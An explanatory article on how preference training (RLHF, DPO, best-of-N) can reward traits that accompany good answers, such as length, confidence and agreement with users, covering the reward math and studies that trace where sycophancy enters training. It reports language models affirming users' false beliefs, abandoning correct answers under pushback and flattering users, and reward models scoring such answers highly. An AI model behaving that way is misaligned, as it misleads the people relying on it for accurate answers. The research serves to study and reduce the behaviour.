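# Separating response quality from undesired behaviour in preference training

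## Preference training and the properties that accompany good answers

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. They rely on it because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a program can check an answer, as with unit tests or formal proofs, developers can reward correctness directly. Programs can't check advice, explanation and most ordinary conversation in this way, so the training signal for these comes from comparisons.

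A preference label records which response won as a whole, but not why. If the winners also tend to be longer, more flattering or more confident than the losers, training can promote these traits along with quality. An undesired property is a trait that tends to occur together with quality but that developers do not want to reward.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes that they have stopped cracking their knuckles because it causes arthritis, and asks whether that was sensible. This belief is one of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sycophancy here means affirming what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Their experiment used three types of response, which can be illustrated with the knuckle question. A bare correction is a single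 sentence such as "That seems wrong to me." An explained correction adds that studies have not found the link and that the popping sound comes from gas in the joint fluid. An agreeing answer congratulates the user and gives a fluent, false account of how cracking wears the cartilage away.

The pipeline starts with a fixed model called the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for a model regarded as a way of choosing responses). This model writes two or more responses to the prompt, such as the explained correction and the agreeing answer. A labeller, either a person or a language model called an LLM judge, then picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, with one response marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect many such pairs over many prompts.

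Next they fit a reward model, which gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In practice it is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. The scores connect to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding ten points to the score of every response to the knuckle question changes no probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

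That formula has no term for accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction. That figure probably overstates the model's preference for agreement, because the bare correction was a stock sentence, while the agreeing answer was a persuasive paragraph that the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts. The model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing answer 45% of the time. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five newer reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy.

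In the last step the developer trains the policy π to earn high scores without straying too far from the reference policy π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The weight β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π_ref, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

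This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by an exponential function of its score, then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. In an invented example, the reference policy gives the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the explained correction 30% and the bare correction 10%, and their scores are 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1, the explained correction rises to 56% and the agreeing answer falls to 41%. At β = 0.5, the explained correction rises to 78% and the agreeing answer falls to 21%. If the scores of these two answers were swapped, as if the labellers had favoured agreement, the agreeing answer would rise to 93% at β = 0.5.

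Two features of the solution matter for everything done to a reward afterwards. The policy can only reweight what the reference policy might already have written; a response with zero probability stays at zero. And the size of a score difference matters as well as its sign, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. (Notation varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

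### Two shortcuts

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy thus implies a reward: a response scores highly if the policy has made it more likely than the reference policy did. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimise on the preference pairs directly:

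loss = −E[ log σ( β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) ) ]

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger for pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly. If the policy has doubled the probability of the explained correction and halved that of the agreeing answer, then at β = 1 it implies an 80% chance that a labeller prefers the correction. DPO removes the separate reward-model stage, but it fits the same labels under the same assumption, so the policy can still learn whatever accompanied quality in the pairs.

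Best-of-N keeps the reward model but does not train the policy. The reference policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. With the invented numbers, the explained correction wins whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens 76% of the time for N = 4 and over 99% for N = 16. N controls how far the output drifts from the reference policy, as β does in training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had taken for the exact value. For N = 4 the limit is about 0.64. Drawing more samples raises the score but also increases drift, and the higher score is only as reliable as the reward model.

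### Which traits make an answer better

By Lamparth and colleagues' test, a trait is spurious if true quality does not change when only that trait varies and the prompt and the response's other traits stay fixed. A compliment on the user's insightful question is a clear example, since adding one before the explained correction gives the user no more information about knuckles. Such a trait can still predict which response labellers choose. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the danger as rewarding attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality.

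The test gives a less clear result for most traits that developers worry about. These traits are partially informative, because they sometimes contribute to quality and sometimes only accompany it.

Length is the standard example of a property that accompanies good answers. A correction that gives reasons is longer than one that doesn't, and better because of those reasons, but adding a paragraph of general remarks would make it longer still without improving it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits quality into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with it. Sometimes the user wants length itself; *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) mentions prompts in which the user explicitly asks for a longer and more detailed answer. The right length also varies with the task. *Preference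 Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) observes that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and that complete answers are rarely succinct.

Response length and quality are hard to separate in real data. In 99.3% of the comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be of higher quality. Human judges preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, but their choices alone can't establish how much they were responding to substance rather than length.

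Agreement with the user likewise needs separating from flattery, because endorsing the knuckle belief is a fault but endorsing a user's correct belief, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, is just a right answer. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore recorded whether each user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The preference for agreement was often, but not always, strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators for a third dataset, Community Alignment, leaned slightly against it.

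Confidence helps the user when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore expect a competent reward model to rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. A flat statement that knuckle cracking destroys cartilage, for example, should rank last. All five of their reward models departed from this ranking by preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones.

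List formatting suits instructions but suits arguments rather badly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from a widely used training set and found that when only one response had list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They also rewrote answers to add structure while keeping the content as constant as they could. On those pairs, reward models and the human majority disagreed only about 15% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the five traits in the study. A developer who wants fewer lists may therefore want something the graders did not ask for, in which case matching the graders' preferences more closely will not produce it.

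Varying one trait at a time is difficult with ordinary preference data, because many different reward functions explain the same choices. Accurate labels do not solve this problem, because a trait that regularly accompanies the better response also predicts which response is labelled better.

### What a separation must achieve

A successful separation raises quality while keeping the property at its intended level, both on prompts where the two conflict and on prompts where they go together. The intended level is rarely zero. For agreement, it is close to zero on the knuckle question and close to one on the smoking question. A model that contradicted both users would no longer be sycophantic, but it would be no more useful. A model that agreed with each user half the time would have a reasonable average rate of agreement but miss the intended level on both questions.

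Fein and colleagues set a similar target for length, asking only that it not affect a reward model's score when correctness is held fixed. Several recent reward models overcorrected. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and on school mathematics problems the models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

Prompts where quality and the property conflict need their own test, because a reward model can do well on other prompts and still do poorly on these. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which two traits, truthfulness and instruction-following, were correlated to varying degrees. Both traits counted towards the true reward, so neither was undesired, but correlated traits are statistically just as hard to separate in either case. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on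 new pairs like the training pairs and 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was reversed. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The two models therefore differed by only 1.7 percentage points on pairs like those they were trained on, compared with 6.7 points on the reversed pairs.

Developers can try to separate quality from an undesired property at several points in the pipeline. They can generate pairs that differ in quality but match in the property, or add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the property. They can have labellers judge quality and the property separately. They can build or repair the reward model so that its quality score excludes the property, or leave the reward model unchanged and constrain the policy during optimisation, for instance by penalising length. They can also use prompts or changes to the model's internal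 activations to account for the property during training. The choice of algorithm narrows these options. DPO has no separate reward model to repair, which leaves the pairs, the labels, the loss and the reference policy. Best-of-N trains no policy, so any correction must change the scores or the candidate responses.

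## How a correlated property is learned and then amplified

A property that merely correlates with quality enters a trained model in two steps. First, fitting the preference pairs gives the property some weight in the reward, which may be a separate model or implicit in a DPO policy. Optimising against that reward then changes how often the policy's responses have the property. This change can be large even when the weight looks negligible.

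### Learning from correct labels

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved that preference training in general puts weight on spurious features, even with unbiased labellers and unlimited data. Their setup assumes that changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed never changes which response people prefer.

The proof relies on two simplifications. One is linear utility, meaning that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training can then change the weights but not how the model represents a response. With one feature for quality and one for length, a preference pair has

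score difference = w_q · d_q + w_s · d_s

Here d_q and d_s are the differences in quality and length, chosen minus rejected, and the weights w_q and w_s start at zero. For both a reward model and DPO, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these differences is ordinary logistic regression. In DPO, the weights measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, multiplied by β. The other simplification is that the weights change only a little, so score differences stay well below one.

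At the start of training, every score difference is zero, so the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one, and all pairs count equally. The first gradient step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature between the better and worse responses. If we code a difference as +1 when the better response has more of the feature and −1 when it has less, the quality difference averages 1 when the labels are correct. If the better response is longer in 70 of 100 pairs and shorter in the other 30, the length difference averages (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. The first step therefore gives length 0.4 times the weight it gives quality, even though length didn't make any of the responses better.

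Later steps can add to that weight or take it away. Under the small-change approximation, the weights settle where

S_qq · w_q + S_qs · w_s = 2 · m_q

S_qs · w_q + S_ss · w_s = 2 · m_s

where m_q and m_s are the average differences and each S is the average product of two differences (S_qs, for example, averages d_q · d_s). Solving for the weight on length gives

w_s = 2 · (S_qq · m_s − S_qs · m_q) / (S_qq · S_ss − S_qs²)

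The numerator contains the two causes that Moya and colleagues identified. One is the mean difference m_s. Chosen responses are longer on average, so length predicts the winner directly. The other is the correlation S_qs between differences in length and differences in quality. *Selective Tie Learning* explains that length picks up the predictive signal of quality through this correlation.

The two terms have opposite signs here, so the causes can offset each other. In the example with differences of +1 and −1, they cancel exactly and length ends with no weight, so the 0.4 describes only the first step. But this cancellation depends on every better response being better by the same amount. If the quality difference is 0.5 in half the pairs and 1.5 in the other half, and the better response is longer 70% of the time in both halves, length ends with about 12% of quality's weight.

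A model can learn to penalise length even when longer and shorter responses are chosen equally often, if differences in length are correlated with differences in quality. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half the pairs, where the quality difference is 1.5, and shorter in the other half, where it is 0.5. Length then gets a negative weight half the size of quality's. This is because the approximate loss is lowest when every pair has the same score difference, and penalising length lowers the score difference in the first half and raises it in the second.

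### How far the theorem reaches

Moya and colleagues state that their result holds "generically", meaning for all datasets except those where the terms happen to cancel. An important exception is when labellers choose the worse response at exactly the rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from quality alone. Logistic regression with unlimited data, run to its optimum, then recovers the true weights. The weight on length is zero, however strongly length correlates with quality, because the quality difference already accounts for every label probability. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) summarises the work as suggesting that preference training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, but this exception shows that the claim is too broad if taken literally.

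Actual training seldom meets the conditions of the exception, partly because it may stop too soon. When Moya and colleagues simulated labels that depended on quality alone, the spurious weight rose early past the value their formula predicts, then drifted down, but was still above that value after 15,000 steps. By then, score differences had also grown past one, outside the range where the formula applies.

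Labels can also be more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model allows. In the length example, the better response always wins, but the model can't produce a probability of 100% from any finite score difference. Putting some weight on length can therefore always reduce the remaining error a little. When the model is trained with the exact loss instead of the approximation, the weight on quality keeps growing for as long as training continues, while the weight on length levels off near 0.42, half the natural logarithm of 70/30. Length's share of the total weight shrinks, but the model still gives the longer of two equally good responses a 60% chance of being preferred.

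Language models probably learn a correlated property such as length mainly because it is easier to represent accurately than quality. A feature that tracks quality with little noise is useful evidence about quality, so a model that predicts labels well should use it. Moya and colleagues tested small neural networks under similar conditions. A hidden quality variable determined the preferences, and the networks received a scrambled mixture of features derived from it. The noise in the causal features had a scale of 1.0, compared with 0.15 for one of the spurious features. On pairs where the spurious correlations were reversed, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

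A further theorem in the same paper explains why more data did not help. It splits the shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample, and it shrinks towards zero as pairs are added. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the new data, and adding pairs from the training distribution does not change it. A weight on length does no harm while length correlates with quality as it did in training. If the correlation disappears, the weight adds noise to the scores, and if the correlation reverses, the weight shifts them in the wrong direction.

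Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better, and the labels always followed them. Street number, lobby size, building age and other irrelevant details tracked a hotel's true value in training. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked value, and 64% when they tracked it in reverse. So it had learned something about good hotels and something about lobbies. The correlation in this test was far tighter than anything a developer is likely to meet with flattery or padding, and the model is small, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary preference data. It does show that the effect survives outside linear models, with every label correct. (The remedy that the paper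 proposes is to add pairs of equally good responses.)

### From a score gap to a changed policy

Shapira and colleagues studied the second step by taking the learned reward as given and starting from the exact solution for the optimised policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Let g be 1 if a response has some property, such as agreeing with the user's error, and 0 if it doesn't. The property's frequency under the optimised policy is then

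E_π[g] = E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]

Subtracting the frequency under the reference policy leaves a covariance:

E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Since Z is positive, the property becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among responses sampled from the reference policy.

The covariance is easiest to follow with two groups. Let a share p of the reference policy's responses agree with the user's error, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) among the agreeing and the correcting responses. The agreeing group's total probability becomes proportional to p · M₁ and the correcting group's to (1 − p) · M₀, so

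new share = p · M₁ / (p · M₁ + (1 − p) · M₀)

Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, except that scores in the agreeing group are higher by d, this ratio is exp(d/β).

Suppose 20% of responses agree with the user's error and score 0.5 higher than the rest. The initial odds of agreement are 0.25. At β = 1 they rise by a factor of 1.65, and agreement reaches about 29%. At β = 0.25 the factor is 7.4, and agreement reaches about 65%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model would learn a gap of 0.5 from labellers who chose the agreeing response in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. A fairly mild preference for agreement in the labels can therefore make a policy that usually corrects the user agree with the error most of the time.

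The final share also depends on the starting share. With the same gap and β = 0.25, a policy that initially agrees 1% of the time ends at only about 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reference policy gives its own answer with high confidence, whatever the user believes, optimisation has little agreement to amplify.

The covariance does not depend on why one group scores higher. For example, a flawless reward might give length no weight, while the reference policy's long answers make up half its output and score 0.5 higher because they contain reasons. Training would then raise the share of long answers to 62% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.25. Growth in a property after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is biased towards it. The growth may be a by-product of a real improvement, and a developer who suppresses it may lose some of that improvement.

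Best-of-N follows a similar law. Shapira and colleagues showed that selecting the best of N responses changes the property's frequency by N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. The change therefore depends only on how the responses are ranked. If every agreeing response outscored every correcting one, whether by 0.5 points or 0.001, best-of-N would return an agreeing response whenever the sample contained one. If 20% of the reference policy's responses agree, this would happen 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. With a KL penalty, a gap of 0.001 would have almost no effect at ordinary values of β.

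### Which preferences produce the gap

Under weak optimisation, when β is large, the covariance with exp(r/β) is close to the covariance with the reward itself, divided by β. The direction of change then depends only on whether agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues traced this average gap back to the labels with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair contains one agreeing and one correcting response to the same prompt. For each such pair, take the probability P that a labeller prefers the agreeing response and convert it into log-odds. The statistic is the average:

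B = E[ log( P / (1 − P) ) ]

where each response counts according to how often the reference policy writes it. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the average reward gap. The statistic concerns agreement with whatever the user happens to believe, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same dispute.

Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. In an invented example, nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible, and labellers prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is blatant flattery, which labellers prefer only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons overall, but the blatant answers lose so heavily that B falls to about −0.09, so very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

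In this example, stronger optimisation raises agreement from 20% to 25% at β = 1 and 53% at β = 0.25, even though agreeing responses score lower on average. The policy drops the blatant flattery and writes more of the plausible kind. Exponential weighting gives most weight to the highest scores in each group, and a group with a lower average can have more of them. Shapira and colleagues constructed the opposite case, in which agreement scores higher on average but a few very high-scoring corrections eventually outweigh that gap. An average gap measured at one strength of optimisation therefore does not reliably predict what happens at another.

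Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model either. In another of their constructions, no set of scores can reproduce the pairwise preferences among four responses. B is about 0.32 in this case, yet the fitted reward is about 0.07 higher for correction. They also proved that the gap is positive whenever B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting preferences on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities involved lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of five percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.56, the log-odds of a 64% preference for agreement. Smaller values of B may well produce a positive gap too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

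Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers would favour agreement. A labeller may like an answer that supports the user and spares them embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the labeller may hold the same misconception and pick the answer that seems true. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling does.

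### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using versions of factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark in which the user applies some pressure. In one version the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In another the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

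Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for prompts that challenged an earlier answer than for those that suggested an answer. Results were similar across the three reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the larger, often private models that developers use now.

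The two instructions also probably changed more than agreement, since a response written to support someone tends to sound warmer and more assured. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. A few prompts are also odd. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is little for a response to correct.

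They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and used the same reward model to apply best-of-N to responses from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on example answers. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Some match was to be expected, since one reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the responses. But the test also showed that a gap measured on responses written to instructions predicted the trend in responses that another model wrote without them. The gap can therefore be used as a warning before any training. The same theory also yields a penalty on agreement.

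There is less evidence about training itself. Shapira and colleagues compared a Llama model with a public version of it trained further by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and found the PPO version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but it is only one pair of models, and the reward gaps they had measured favoured correction on most prompts. A minority of large gaps favouring agreement could outweigh a majority of small ones favouring correction. Another possible explanation is that the covariance formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. A habit of agreement that is rewarded on some prompts may therefore spread to others where the reward favours correction. The comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

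## Which stage of training introduces the behaviour

A developer who wants to keep a behaviour out of a model needs to know which stage of training introduces it. If it comes from the preference labels, better labels or a corrected reward should prevent it. If the model already has the behaviour before preference training starts, those corrections have to remove it, and changing the earlier training data may work better. Researchers have measured sycophancy stage by stage, and their results conflict.

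### The case against human raters

Sharma and colleagues gave the older account in 2023. They found sycophancy in five deployed assistants, and found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. On this account, raters reward agreement, and preference training then teaches the model to agree.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, for excessive flattery. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That may well explain why the update flattered more than the previous version, but it doesn't show where the tendency came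 from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, observe that later papers widely repeated the case against preference training without testing it against earlier stages of training.

In their audit, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a fairly weak preference for agreement in raters' labels. Raters favoured the more agreeable response by a net margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that both responses were equally agreeable. Some of the preference was warranted, since the margin was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in HH-RLHF.

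This weakens the older account, but the labels could still contribute to the behaviour. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, and strong optimisation can turn a preference of that size into a large change in behaviour. A model might also learn from the valid claims that agreement is rewarded in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so their audit doesn't show whether either effect occurs.

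In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of an LLM judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had another model write a scoring rubric for each. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts under these rubrics, compared with 36.9% under rubrics for the opposite values. So a judge's instructions can introduce sycophancy without a human rater, though the difference was only three percentage points even with values chosen to produce sycophancy.

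### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues tested the older account by measuring sycophancy in checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers publish after each stage of training. They used three model families: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Each begins with a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and a related method for SmolLM3.

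The researchers ran three tests on every checkpoint:

- **Rebuttals.** The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a user insists on a particular wrong answer, in some cases citing expertise or an invented paper. The score is the share of correct answers that become incorrect.
- **Opinions.** A user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% is neutral.
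- **Advice.** A judge model checks whether responses to personal questions validate the user emotionally, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

In all nine combinations of model family and test, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In OLMo 3, DPO added only 2.2 points to the opinion score, while a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 11.7.

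The 92% figure is a ratio of raw scores, which makes the stages look more alike than they are. Tülu 3 sided with the user on 84.8% of opinion questions after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. Counting only the excess over a neutral 50%, the SFT score was 83% of the DPO score. Much of the SFT excess was present before SFT, since the base model already sided with the user 72.1% of the time. The advice score is an average that leaves out some of the largest changes. For example, on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of evasive responses from 65.8% to 83.9% in OLMo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% in Tülu 3. DPO also made OLMo 3 less likely to accept the poster's framing, so the omitted measures did not all move in the same direction.

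A behaviour that scores high after SFT may already have been present in the base model. On the rebuttal test, all three base models scored higher than their SFT versions; OLMo 3 fell from 78.4% to 60.5%. But on the advice test, the share of OLMo 3's responses that validated the user on open-ended questions rose from 26% to 84% after SFT. Many of the base model's responses were incoherent, but even among the coherent ones, only 47% validated the user.

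Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. In each final model's activations, they found a direction that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, then scored each training example by how strongly it activated that direction. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every model family came from SFT.

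This is weaker evidence than the checkpoint scores. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of mathematical word problems, and their solutions don't seem to flatter anyone, so the direction may track something besides sycophancy. Also, preference training learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which an average over the data does not measure. The chosen responses did score higher than the rejected ones in all three families.

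Preferences could also matter indirectly. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so a habit that OLMo 3 learned by imitation may have entered those models through ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

### A rise at the preference stage

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues found that preference training had a large effect on one of the same models, OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected with one of 11 messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." None of these messages named another answer. OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed close to 32% through the final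 stage.

The preference data contain almost nothing that looks like a cause of sycophancy. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs come from conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the model did not give up a correct answer under pressure in any of them. An LLM judge detected agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Learning from these overt examples should have made a model less sycophantic.

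Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the responses. For about half the pairs, the developers of OLMo 3 used a method called delta learning, in which a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) writes every chosen response and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected one. The label records only which model wrote each response, because nobody compares the two.

The consequence follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Let p_C and p_R be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to a response. For two responses A and B, one from each model, the probability that A is the chosen one is

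p_C(A) · p_R(B) / (p_C(A) · p_R(B) + p_C(B) · p_R(A))

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for the score

r(x, y) = log(p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x))

The reward that best explains the labels is therefore high for anything the chosen model writes more often than the rejected model does, including accurate statements but also any other habit. On the pushback test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Few training pairs contain pushback, so for this difference to affect the student, it must learn something more general from ordinary answers and apply it to pushback. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, but the experiments suggest that it happens.

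The researchers generated new responses with nine models from three families and trained 15 OLMo 3 students on different pairings. They then tried to predict how often each student gave way from ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates of the models that wrote its chosen and rejected responses. This value accounted for about three quarters of the variation among students (R² = 0.76). The student trained on the original Qwen pairing gave way 35% of the time according to the main text and 38% according to the appendix. When the labels on the same pairs were reversed, the student's rate was 0.6%, well below that of the SFT checkpoint.

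Reversing the labels does not fix the problem, though. The reversed student answered 39% of the full question set correctly, compared with 58% for the original, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice. It still gave way to 82% of objections that named a specific wrong option.

Some pairings fit the explanation badly. Qwen3-14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so using the 14B model's responses as chosen and the 4B model's as rejected should have had little effect on the student. Instead, the student's rate roughly doubled from its SFT level, to 24.5%. A gap in general ability, or something that goes with it, probably raises the rate as well. The OLMo 2 results fit the explanation better. The 7B model gave way more often than the 32B model, and the student gave way more often when the 7B model wrote the chosen responses (17.9%) than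 when the 32B model did (11.9%).

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the chosen responses alone. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate to only 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected responses produced rates from 32% to 45%. Fine-tuning trains the student to imitate everything in a chosen response, including whatever it shares with the rejected one. A contrastive method rewards the difference between the two, which can push the student beyond either teacher. This fits the case of a student that gave way 35% of the time, although the model that wrote its chosen responses did so only 13.6% of the time.

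Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by removing the DPO training pairs that seemed most responsible for it. They measured how DPO had changed the model's activations on the test questions, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses matched that change. Removing the top 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although in earlier work removing the top 30,000 by this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. A second method selected the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that should have most encouraged the model to yield, but training on them under OLMo 3's normal settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

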